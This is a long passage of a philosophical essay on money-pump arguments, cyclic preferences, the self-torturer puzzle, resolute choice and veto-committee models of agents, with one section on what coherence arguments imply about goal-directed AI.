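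Rabinowicz himself doubted whether exploitability always proves irrationality. He compared cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that requires people's present probabilities to match the ones they expect to have later. Suppose a woman knows that after four drinks she will feel sure she can drive safely. She sensibly gives little weight to that future opinion, and so violates Reflection. A persistent bookmaker could offer her bets now and later that together guarantee her a loss, yet her present opinion seems reasonable. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the question open in their joint paper, but Gustafsson's later book argued for the stronger conclusion.

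The comparison has limits, because the woman loses money through a change of mind she disapproves of in advance, while Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout and endorses all of them. He therefore can't blame his loss on a later self with impaired judgement.

### When outcomes count as the same

Mr. S. could also defend himself by describing his options more fully. He prefers A less $20 to B when he compares them on their own. But if he accepts the dean's first offer, he will have A less $20 *when he could have had A for nothing*. He might find that humiliating and prefer B to it. He would then refuse to pay, take B when it came, and lose no money.

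Dividing outcomes in this way can be legitimate. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences appear to form a cycle. But staying at home makes him a coward if he does it to avoid the mountains, though not if he does it to avoid Rome. The two ways of staying at home are therefore different outcomes for him, and he can reasonably care about the difference.

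To stop people from excusing every cycle in this way, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. A person may rationally care about cowardice, so the two ways of staying at home remain distinct. Presumably nobody has a reason to care which side of the desk a contract was lying on, so that detail does not make two outcomes distinct.

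The argument now depends on whether it is irrational to mind having paid for something that was once free, as Gustafsson argues it is. By the third of the dean's original trades, Mr. S. has already lost the chance to keep A for free, and minding this is like sitting through a bad film because one has paid for the ticket. The upfront pump is a harder case, because at the first offer Mr. S. hasn't lost anything yet. Gustafsson answers that if Mr. S. refuses to pay, the dean can no longer exploit him, so he has no reason at the later steps to depart from his usual preferences and will take B. He therefore knows from the start that he won't end up with A for free, and should regard that chance as already lost.

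This is less convincing than the upfront pump. A man who hates looking foolish need not be making a mistake about past costs. He may care about how other people treat him, just as the traveller cares about not being a coward. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may rationally prefer goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Still, the defence helps only someone who minds looking foolish. If Mr. S. cares only about rank and money, then "a full professorship, less $20" describes everything that matters to him about the outcome, and he has no reason to refuse.

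Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an essay on what these arguments tell us about AI, made a related point about whole histories of the world. Take any agent at all, and give a history the number 1 if the agent acts throughout it exactly as it in fact would, and 0 otherwise:

u(h) = 1 if the agent's actions in h are the ones it would in fact take, and u(h) = 0 if not.

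The agent's behaviour always maximises this function. Even when Mr. S. pays the dean $60, he maximises a utility function that ranks a history with those three payments above every alternative. The cycle disappears, just as it does when A in spring and A in autumn count as different options.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up back where she started with less money, but she has not been money-pumped, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

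Her trip also shows that we can't just compare what people have at the beginning and the end. The description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, such as a week in Paris. But the money-pump argument works only if the description leaves out the mere fact that the agent accepted some offers and refused others. We can justify leaving this out either by agreeing with Gustafsson that no rational agent would care about it, or by finding that the particular agent does not.

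### From exploitable agents to consistent ones

So far the argument has been about what preferences an agent ought to have, but some writers on AI have used it to predict what preferences capable agents will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is an influential example. He imagines someone with cyclic tastes in pizza who pays a penny to exchange mushroom for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy, in this case keeping the first slice, does strictly better.

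He extends the idea to rates of exchange. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. No fixed relative value for apples and oranges could explain all her trades. Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent doesn't waste things it wants, we can view it as having consistent utilities. (Elliott Thornley disputes the general claim in *There are no coherence theorems*, mainly on account of agents whose preferences have gaps.)

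Even if we accept this conclusion, it applies only to agents that avoid waste, and doesn't establish how many agents do. Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He suggests that a very intelligent machine would still look coherent to us, since we couldn't spot its mistakes. That may be a reason to describe the machine as if it had a utility function, but it isn't evidence that its preferences are free of cycles.

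Shah argued against a further inference, from coherence to goal-directed behaviour. He didn't formally define goal-directedness, but a goal-directed agent is roughly one that steers towards certain results in many different situations and gathers the resources it needs. People who worry about advanced AI often have such agents in mind. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So we can't infer that a system is goal-directed from the fact that it maximises a utility function. Fernandez accepts the argument but thinks it misses an important connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness.

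Grace also accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour. Her example is a creature that only twitches on the ground, which might have a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. But she argues that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits the twitching, the twitching may frustrate the creature's actual preferences. If the creature can notice this and change, it probably will.

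She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second will drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants a good membership and more money for its owner, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two, though it might instead have wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

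Grace identifies three ways such pressure could work. An agent might revise its own preferences, its designers might revise them, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. She expects the result to be an agent much like the original but with less internal conflict. For example, an agent unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen might settle on twelve. It would be unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It would also be more goal-directed, because it would waste less effort working against itself.

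Grace presents this as a guess about which changes are likely, and it is a plausible one. She doesn't claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution far longer, so the human record may be a poor guide.

The pressure can make an agent consistent only if, among other things, the agent has preferences that its own choices can frustrate. Grace doubts that coherence arguments apply directly to a creature that only tends to behave in certain ways, although its makers may still want to change it if it wastes their money.

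The agent must also face real opportunities for loss. Gustafsson needs only a possible dean, but to take Mr. S.'s money, a dean would have to exist, know what Mr. S. prefers and be able to supply all three contracts. An agent can also lose without an exploiter. In an example of Steve Omohundro's that Yudkowsky repeats, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis. But an agent that rarely meets the options in its cycle may never lose anything. Even if it does, finding the cycle may take more effort than the losses justify, since a hundred options make 4,950 pairs to compare.

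Finally, the agent or its designers must be able to notice the conflict and revise the preferences, and must want to. Grace admits that she isn't sure whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights. Mr. S. shows why this is a difficult question. After the dean's three trades he has A and is $60 poorer, which he plainly likes less than having A and the $60. Yet each trade took him to something he preferred:

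A, $60 poorer ≻ B, $40 poorer ≻ C, $20 poorer ≻ A,

where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". To conclude that he has lost, he must trust the direct comparison over the three steps. He has good reason to, because the two outcomes differ only in money, whereas each of the steps involves a difficult judgement about pay and rank.

That still doesn't tell him which judgement to change. He can break the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences. The resulting order might be A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B, so any of the contracts could rank first. If all we know is that Mr. S. will become consistent, we can't predict which job he will want.

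He could also stop losing money without changing his preferences. He might refuse to discuss contracts with the dean, or decide in advance to turn down every offer and keep to that decision. An agent that did either would survive competition that removes agents for losing money, even though its preferences were still cyclic.

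## Whether an agent with cyclic preferences can make and keep a plan

Mr. S. could protect himself from the dean by deciding in advance to turn down every offer. He would have to choose that plan over the alternatives and keep to it when the dean offered a contract he liked better. His cyclic preferences make both difficult. Even without cyclic preferences, competing goals can ruin a long-range plan if a person acts on different goals on different days.

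### A rival for every plan

Suppose the dean returns to his original three trades but charges only for the last one. He will offer C in exchange for A, then B for C, and finally A for B and $20. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, the dean stops making offers. Mr. S. can therefore choose among four plans.

| Plan | Result | Results he would prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept nothing | A | C |
| Accept one trade | C | B |
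| Accept two trades | B | A, or A and $20 poorer |
| Accept all three | A, $20 poorer | A, or C |

Whichever plan he considers, another leads to something he prefers, so there is no best plan for him to choose. More information about the contracts wouldn't change that.

He needs a rule that works without a best option. Gustafsson considers the uncovered-choice rule, which Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, traces to work on tournaments from 1980. If Leeds beat York, and also beat every team that York beat, then Leeds covers York, and York has a poor claim to the title. In the same way, option Y covers option X if

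Y ≻ X, and Y ≻ Z for every available Z such that X ≻ Z.

The rule permits an agent to choose any option that no other option covers.

For Mr. S., A covers "A, $20 poorer" because he prefers A to it, and A also beats B, the only option it beats. Nothing covers A itself, since the only option he prefers to A is C, and C does not beat B, as A does. Nothing covers B or C either, for similar reasons. So the rule lets him aim at any of the three contracts, but not at paying $20 for the one he already has, which seems like good advice.

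But Gustafsson shows that he can still end up paying if he applies the rule afresh at each step. Suppose he plans to accept two trades and stop at B, which the rule permits. He trades A for C, and then C for B. When the dean makes the third offer, only two results remain, B and "A, $20 poorer". He prefers the second, so it now covers B, and the rule requires him to pay. The rule forbade this outcome at the start only because it was covered by A, which he could still have kept for free but has since traded away.

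His mistake was to choose a plan without asking whether he would carry it out. Foresight prevents that mistake, but the upfront money pump also works against agents with foresight.

### Parts that undo each other's work

A person's plan can also fail when conflicting goals alternately control what she does. Suppose a woman has a savings account and a current account. On odd days one sub-agent, the saver, is in control and moves one unit of money into savings. On even days another, the spender, is in control and moves one unit back. The bank takes a fee of 0.1 units from the current account for each transfer. After 20 days her savings are unchanged, and she has paid 2 units in fees.

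Both sub-agents can have consistent preferences. Suppose the saver values each unit in savings at 1 and each unit in the current account at ½, and the spender does the reverse. A transfer into savings adds 1 unit there and takes 1.1 units from the current account, so the saver gains 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. A transfer back takes 1 unit from savings and adds 0.9 units to the current account, so the spender gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Every transfer benefits the sub-agent that makes it, but all 20 together leave the saver worse off by 1 and the spender worse off by 2.

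Looking ahead does not stop the saver and the spender from moving the money back and forth. If the saver leaves the money alone on Monday, the spender will still take a unit out of savings on Tuesday, which leaves the saver 0.55 worse off. If the saver makes the usual transfer and the spender reverses it, the saver loses only 0.1 in fees. The spender faces the same problem in reverse. Both would prefer that neither touched the savings, but neither can ensure this alone, so they would have to make a bargain.

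Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, describes the general difficulty that two conflicting goals may each be precise enough to guide action but together guide it in opposite directions. She doesn't think having both goals is always irrational. The conflict is worst when the agent has no clear principle for deciding which goal takes priority, and here priority depends on the date.

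The woman's preferences change every midnight, but they do not form a cycle. A rule such as "keep ten units in savings" would end the waste if she could get both sub-agents to follow it. Mr. S. has the same preferences every day, but they form a cycle, so whichever option he picks, he prefers another.

### The self-torturer

According to the money-pump argument, Mr. S. should get rid of his cyclic preferences. Some philosophers reply that certain cycles are reasonable, and that a sensible agent can live with them by planning. Their main example comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where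 it was. He may then leave it there, or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it back.

He has good reason to advance each week, since he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. But at setting 1,000 he will be in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. His preferences are therefore

0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ … ≺ 999 ≺ 1,000 ≺ 0.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn compares the self-torturer to people who like to eat but also care about their appearance. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives the example of a doughnut shop on the way to the train. However many doughnuts he has already eaten, one more makes practically no difference to his weight or bank account, but he would not want the results of eating one every time he walked past.

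A defender of the usual rules can deny that the self-torturer's preferences are reasonable. If the harm from 1,000 steps outweighs $10 million, then the harm from the average step outweighs $10,000, so some steps must be bad bargains even though he can't feel them. The coffee drinker could have reasoned the same way about her lumps of sugar.

*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) discusses Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's more careful version of this reply. Suppose the self-torturer tries each setting many times and describes how it feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7%, and the next setting "slightly painful" 96% and "moderately painful" 4%. She then has evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more on average.

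Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how often she would use certain words on other occasions. They add that some cases don't involve gradually increasing harm. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces the same trade-off every time. She may always prefer to smoke the next one, and still prefer never smoking to smoking for the rest of her life.

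The smoking example is weaker than it looks. Let b be the pleasure of one cigarette, p the chance that it causes cancer, and L the badness of cancer. The pleasure of n cigarettes is nb, and the chance that they cause cancer is at most np. If a lifetime of smoking is not worth the risk, then nb < npL, so b < pL. In that case, even one cigarette is not worth its risk, and the smoker's mistake is to treat a tiny risk as zero. However, this reply is harsh, because it implies that she shouldn't smoke even one cigarette at a wedding.

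### Stopping the dial

Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there. White uses the example of setting 300, which would earn the man $3 million. When he gets there he will prefer 301, but he knew that from the beginning. On Quinn's view, a reasonable plan still binds an agent unless he learns something relevant that he did not foresee when he made it.

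Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She has $10,000 more than she planned and feels no different than she did at 25.

White's broader objection is that the self-torturer can go wrong without breaking a plan. A man might make no plan because he assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and then go all the way to 1,000. White argues that his mistake wasn't simply failing to plan, because a second man who also made no plan but stopped at a sensible setting would have done nothing seriously irrational. White therefore proposes to judge the self-torturer's choices by the plans that it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one.

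In some versions of the case, foresight alone is enough. Suppose that refusing an advance ends the offers. Suppose also that the man prefers the lower of two settings if they are at least 200 apart and the higher one is above 400, and otherwise prefers the higher one. Backward induction then gives the following results:

| Current setting | Where advancing would lead | His choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
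| 801 to 999 | 1,000 | Advance |
| 800 | 1,000 | Stop |
| 601 to 799 | 800 | Advance |
| 600 | 800 | Stop |
| 401 to 599 | 600 | Advance |
| 400 | 600 | Stop |
| 0 to 399 | 400 | Advance |

Starting from 0, he advances to 400 and stops with $4 million. He would move to 401 if he could stop there, but he knows that he would then continue to 600. He never acts against his preferences, and he needs no resolve. His past choices don't affect his reasoning, so it respects decision-tree separability.

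This solution is fragile because it requires him to know exactly where his preferences switch, although the case is interesting partly because the switch is vague. If he slips and advances to 401, he will go on to 600. In Quinn's version he can change his mind the following week, so he must also trust himself to keep refusing.

### Judging the whole series

Tenenbaum and Raffman stop looking for the step at which the self-torturer goes wrong. White explains their account with the example of writing a book. The project is vague in that nobody can say exactly what would count as finishing it well. It requires plenty of typing, but not on any particular morning, so the author can fail to write the book without ever skipping a necessary session. Her irrationality is "top-down", meaning that it belongs to the whole pattern of her behaviour and not to any one choice.

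The self-torturer likewise has the vague project of living a fairly comfortable life. Advancing every week ruins that project, although no single advance does. If pursuing such a project is ever rational, he must sometimes be permitted to act for its sake even when another option looks better at that moment. So he may stop, although he is never required to stop at any particular setting.

Gustafsson argues instead that if a person's beliefs and preferences are rational but a series of her choices is not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. We make choices one at a time, so a rule against only the series would never require her to choose differently at any particular moment. Tenenbaum and Raffman can reply that she has some guidance, since she knows that she may stop and that she must not go on forever. Most people treat tasks without a fixed deadline this way. But Tenenbaum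 and Raffman can't tell her when stopping changes from permitted to required.

The account may also be a version of the heap paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Philosophers don't usually take this as a reason to revise logic or arithmetic wholesale. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects likewise give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice if they merely produce instances of the paradox. He thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument to the contrary fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

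Chrisoula Andreou argues in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2020) that it is misleading to say the man's choices lead him to something he likes less than what he started with. Because his preferences are cyclic, wherever he stops, there is another option he would have preferred. At setting 300, for example, he would rather be at 301. So his preference for 0 over 1,000 can't by itself make 1,000 an unacceptable place to stop.

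Andreou's own account, which Thoma describes from the later book *Choosing Well* (2023), adds a different kind of judgement. People compare options, but they also think of them as great, good, poor or terrible. Some of the settings are good and others are terrible, but the boundaries are vague, so no single step takes the man from a clearly good setting to a clearly worse category. Andreou therefore applies her requirement to whole series of choices, which should not leave a person in a lower category than necessary. The man may stop at 300 or 301, but not at 1,000.

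This helps less with the case of Mr. S., since a full professorship is presumably still a good job after he has paid the dean $20. For such cases, Andreou adds a principle against ending up with an option that is worse in one respect than another the agent could have had, and otherwise identical to it.

Thoma thinks the uncovered-choice rule can achieve the same result using preferences alone, as long as the agent applies it once to the entire series. Mr. S. then must not finish with "A, $20 poorer", because he could have had A. If he has traded his way to B, he must refuse the dean's third offer even though he prefers it. The self-torturer must not finish at 1,000. He prefers 1,000 only to the settings just below it, which feel the same and pay less. He prefers 300 to those settings and to 1,000, so 300 covers 1,000.

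Both accounts require people to choose against their preferences at some steps. Thoma points out that this is less strange than it sounds, because if Mr. S. had all three contracts on the desk and had to take one, he would prefer another to whichever he chose. On her view, the real obstacle to such accounts is the widespread assumption that rationality concerns only what an agent is like at a single time.

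Thoma also doubts that we should treat an agent's preferences as final. We usually form a preference between two options late in deliberation, after thinking about what is good and bad in each, and we can make mistakes along the way. Mr. S. may care about rank and money in an orderly way and still misjudge how they add up in one of his three comparisons. If so, his cycle is a mistake even if planning limits the damage from it.

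In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), Duncan MacIntosh argues that it isn't irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose on the basis of them. An agent who prefers each higher setting to the one before it should therefore go on to the last, setting 1,000. Few people will want to accept this conclusion, but it is hard to avoid for anyone who holds both that the self-torturer's preferences are rational and that rationality always means choosing the preferred option at each step.

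### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

Quinn assumed that "better than" is transitive, so that even if the self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, the facts about which settings are better for him are not. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin challenged this assumption in the 1990s.

Their argument compares pains of different intensity and length, starting with a year of terrible torture. Most people would judge a slightly milder pain that lasts three times as long to be worse. A still milder pain that lasts three times longer again seems worse than that one. After 20 such steps, we might reach a mild headache that lasts about 3.5 billion years. Each pain in the series seems worse than the one before, so transitivity implies that the headache is worse than the torture. But many people judge that a mild headache of any length is better than a year of torture. If all of these judgements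 are correct, "better than" is cyclic.

Unlike the self-torturer, someone making these comparisons can easily tell each pain from the next. Temkin's explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. Length determines which pain is worse when the two are nearly equal in intensity, but intensity does when one is agony and the other is trivial. Mr. S. compares contracts in much the same way, choosing by rank when the salaries are similar. Temkin holds that value itself may have this structure, so that a person who saw it accurately would have cyclic preferences. If so, it would be odd to call her irrational for preferring what was in fact better.

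A person can avoid the circle by rejecting one of the judgements. Someone who measures suffering by multiplying intensity by length will say that the headache is far worse than the torture. Someone who thinks extra time matters less and less as a pain goes on will say that, at some point in the series, the longer and milder pain is better. Either view rejects a judgement that many people find obvious. The judgement about the headache is probably easier to doubt, because nobody has a reliable sense of what 3.5 billion years of anything would be like.

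Even if Rachels and Temkin are right, Mr. S. can't find a best plan. Their argument would show only that an agent with this problem isn't always at fault.

### Resolute choice and intentions

Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), thought that an agent could solve such problems by sticking to plans made earlier. Suppose Mr. S. faces the upfront money pump, in which he can pay $20 to keep A, or refuse and receive offers of B and then C. He plans to refuse everything. When he is offered C, he prefers it to A, but he keeps A because that was his plan.

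The argument for resolve is that it leaves Mr. S. better off by his own standards. A resolute Mr. S. ends up with A and pays nothing, while an otherwise identical man who lacks resolve ends up with A and $20 less. Both would prefer the first result.

Resolve does not settle which plan he should adopt, however. He could resolve just as firmly to refuse B and accept C, and he prefers C to A. So he also needs something like the uncovered-choice rule to choose among plans, and under that rule he may pick any of the three contracts. His choice is somewhat arbitrary, but keeping to it is enough to defeat the dean.

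On Michael Bratman's account, people form intentions because they don't have time to decide everything afresh. An intention settles some questions in advance, and people can then build further plans on it. Edvardsson Björnberg, drawing on Bratman, says that goals filter the options a person takes seriously. Someone who means to submit a philosophy paper on Thursday won't spend the week wondering whether to go climbing in remote mountains. Intentions can change, but a sensible person doesn't reconsider them every few minutes.

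Mr. S. might be able to use this filter. If he has accepted contract A and stopped thinking about the others, he may throw the dean's letters away unread. He then keeps his plan without comparing C with A, so he doesn't have to choose against a preference he feels at the time.

White reports that Bratman also considers it irrational to abandon a plan if one can foresee regretting that choice. The self-torturer at 300 should expect such regret, because the plan was his best hope of not going on to 1,000. This principle is less helpful to Mr. S. at the dean's last offer, because if he takes C, no further trades follow and he will have a contract he prefers to the one he gave up. The principle also gives no clear answer about the person who stops at 26 instead of 25.

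Tenenbaum doubts that intentions need special rules. In *Rational Powers in Action III Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends*, he argues that the supposed rules are either spurious or follow directly from the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends, once we apply it to actions that go on for a long time. On his view, the self-torturer should stop somewhere because he wants a comfortable life, whether or not he ever intended to stop at 300.

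### Objections to resoluteness

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops seeming attractive once someone explains how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and concludes that none of them works as a defence of cyclic preferences.

On the most straightforward version, Mr. S. follows his plan even though, all things considered, he prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson replies that this preference already takes account of everything Mr. S. cares about, so acting against it is irrational. Mr. S. might say that the plan saved him $20. That was a good reason to adopt it, but by the last offer he will keep the money whether he takes C or not, so following the plan now just leaves him with the contract he likes less.

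Adopting the plan might change what he wants, so that he prefers A to everything else. He would then have no trouble turning down the dean. But if he can escape the money pump only by giving up his cyclic preferences, Gustafsson says, the money-pump argument has succeeded, because it was an argument against those preferences.

A plan might instead work by removing the agent's ability to depart from it, as when Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. Gustafsson points out that a decision alone doesn't usually do this. Someone who has decided to give up doughnuts can still walk into the shop. If Mr. S. does have a way to bind himself to his plan, that is an option the original problem did not include. And if binding himself costs $30, he will do better to pay the dean his $20.

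Two more versions appeal to a desire to be steadfast. The first treats it as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks such a desire belongs among Mr. S.'s ordinary preferences. The second version already places it there, so the last choice is between "A, having kept the plan" and "C, having broken it", and he can prefer the former without acting against any preference. Gustafsson objects that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep it, and compares keeping it for that reason to caring about past costs.

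Under the mildest version, people should keep to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. This doesn't help Mr. S., who prefers to leave his. It matters more for people whose preferences are incomplete.

Gustafsson's objections make a good case that resolve doesn't show cyclic preferences to be rational, but a much weaker case that people can't be resolute. A man who acts against his preferences, comes to love his present job, or takes pride in being steadfast will keep A and his $20, whether or not his reasons are good.

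In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz granted that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denied that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He suggested that rationality in action is local, meaning that each act is judged by whether it is rational at the time, and a series of acts does not have to meet any further standard.

That view is awkward for McClennen, since it implies that Mr. S. can take C at the last step without making any mistake. It is also awkward for some critics of cyclic preferences. If a series of choices has no further standard to meet, a bad overall result doesn't show that anyone acted irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this difficulty by criticising the preferences rather than the acts.

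The post *On Money-Pump Arguments* goes further and rejects decision-tree separability, which it says Gustafsson's case against resoluteness depends on. It claims that an agent can have reason to act for the sake of branches of the tree it did not take, and that some decision problems reward agents who do so. The post doesn't work through such a problem, and a defender of separability could accept that some exist without accepting that Mr. S. faces one.

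### No best plan, or no plan at all

Gustafsson's side has to assume that adopting a plan gives an agent no reason to carry it out once she prefers something else. Defenders of resolve have to assume that it does, even after the plan has done all the good it can. Andreou, Thoma, and Tenenbaum and Raffman can avoid that claim, but they have to accept that a series of choices can be irrational even when the agent follows reasonable preferences at every step. None of these assumptions is obviously true, and the self-torturer example doesn't settle the dispute, because each side can explain why he should stop somewhere.

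The thesis that an agent with inconsistent objectives cannot pursue any coherent plan could mean that no plan is best for such an agent. That is true of Mr. S. and his three contracts, but not of every agent with cyclic preferences. If the dean also offered a full professorship at $7,000, Mr. S. would prefer it to A, B and C. Taking it would then be his best plan, even though his preferences among the other three would still be cyclic.

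Even on Gustafsson's assumptions, an agent with cyclic preferences can follow some plans, so the thesis is false if it means that such an agent can't follow any. In the upfront money pump, if Mr. S. uses foresight, he plans to pay $20 and leave, and then does so. The plan is coherent, and he never wants to abandon it. But without resolve he can't carry out the plan of refusing every offer, although he would prefer its result. A cycle therefore limits which plans an agent can trust itself to complete, and the agent may have to settle for one that is plainly worse than another on the list.

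The stronger reading fits the saver and the spender better. Either can draw up a sensible budget, but it will last only until midnight, so they need a decision that holds on both odd and even days. Removing a cycle would not help, because neither has cyclic preferences.

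## The mind as a committee whose members hold vetoes

The saver and the spender wasted money because each could move it without the other's consent. Suppose the bank required both to sign every transfer. A transfer into savings would leave the spender 0.6 worse off, so the spender would refuse. A transfer back would leave the saver 0.55 worse off, so the saver would refuse. The money would stay where it was, and the woman would pay no fees.

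A veto committee consists of several sub-agents, each with its own utility function, and makes only changes that leave none of them worse off. In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued that people could use such a committee almost anywhere they now model something as an agent with one utility function.

### Two members and four pizzas

Wentworth's example is a committee that chooses a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If each member gives 1 to a pizza with its topping and 0 to a pizza without it, we can write the four possible pizzas as pairs of numbers, with the pepperoni member's number first:

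plain (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both (1, 1).

| Change | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain to pepperoni | Gains 1 | No change | Passes |
| Plain to mushroom | No change | Gains 1 | Passes |
| Plain to both | Gains 1 | Gains 1 | Passes |
| Pepperoni to both | No change | Gains 1 | Passes |
| Mushroom to both | Gains 1 | No change | Passes |
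| Pepperoni to mushroom | Loses 1 | Gains 1 | Vetoed |
| Mushroom to pepperoni | Gains 1 | Loses 1 | Vetoed |

The five changes that pass would each cost at least one member something in reverse, so the committee vetoes all five reversals too.

The committee can't have cyclic preferences, because neither member's number ever falls. If a series of changes brought the committee back to the pizza it started with, both numbers would be back where they began. Neither could have risen along the way, because it would then have had to fall. So every change left both members as well off as before, and none reflected a strict preference. The committee also can't pay to go round in a circle, as long as its members like money.

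If each of the car buyer's three goals had held a veto instead of a vote, she would have kept whichever car she had. Mr. S. would also have kept his contract, because his two goals conflict over every exchange.

Neither of them would be indifferent, however. Suppose each member also values a dollar at 0.1. A committee that was indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom would trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza and a dollar. But the pepperoni member values that package at only 0.1, a loss of 0.9, and so vetoes the trade. The committee therefore has a preferential gap between the two pizzas. The gap is limited, because a mushroom pizza with $10 is worth (1, 2), and the pepperoni member no longer objects.

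### Order dimension

Wentworth also argued that some veto committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite number of options, provided they contain no cycle. (He assumes that preferences carry over, so that an agent who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A.)

To build the committee, draw an arrow from each option to every option that the agent prefers to it. Because the arrows never form a cycle, you can write the options in a line so that every arrow points to the right, usually in more than one way. Appoint one member for each possible line, and let the member's utility for an option be the option's position in that line, counting from the left.

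If the agent prefers B to A, then B is to the right of A in every line, so every member gains from a change from A to B. If the agent has a gap between A and B, no chain of arrows connects the two, so we could add an arrow in either direction without creating a circle. Some lines therefore put A first and others put B first, which means one member will veto the change from A to B and another will veto the change back. The committee therefore has exactly the agent's preferences.

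The pizzas have only two such lines, because plain must come first and both toppings must come last. Other committees often need fewer members than there are lines. If someone has gaps between all three of the dean's contracts, there are six lines, but two members are enough: one who ranks the contracts A, B, C and one who ranks them C, B, A. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences.

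A third topping raises the dimension to three. Suppose that an agent likes pepperoni, mushrooms and olives, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. It has a gap between a pizza with only olives and one with pepperoni and mushrooms, so some member must rank the olive pizza higher. That member can't also rank a pizza with only pepperoni above one with mushrooms and olives. If it did, its ranking would run

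olives ≻ pepperoni and mushrooms ≻ pepperoni ≻ mushrooms and olives ≻ olives,

which is a cycle. The same reasoning applies to any pair of toppings, so the committee needs a separate member for each. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

As with the apple and the orange, we could instead give each option a single number, where a higher number doesn't always imply a preference. Plain, pepperoni, mushroom and both could be 1, 2, 3 and 4, but we could just as well swap the 2 and the 3. Wentworth thinks this description is misleading because it suggests that the agent secretly prefers one topping, when it would keep whichever one it had.

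The construction produces committee members whether or not the mind has any parts, so it supports only the weaker claim that a mind with gaps in its preferences behaves *as if* it were a committee. When a reader raised this point, Wentworth offered an evolutionary reason to expect real sub-agents. If a random mutation changes what one member of a veto committee wants, the result is still a veto committee without cycles. In most other designs, a mutation could easily introduce a cycle and waste resources. He offered this as a conjecture, and it assumes that mutations alter the members but not the veto rule, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

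### Path dependence and hidden state

A committee's final choice can depend on where it starts and which offers come first. If it has a plain pizza, it will accept either topping and then refuse to exchange that topping for the other. Two identical committees could therefore end up with different pizzas.

Some agents' preferences also depend on how they reached their present position. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict if we define each state only by the traveller's current city, but not if we also include where he came from. An observer who looks only at the current city misses this information, so it is a hidden state. If we describe the states fully and the preferences contain no cycle, we can build a committee for them as before.

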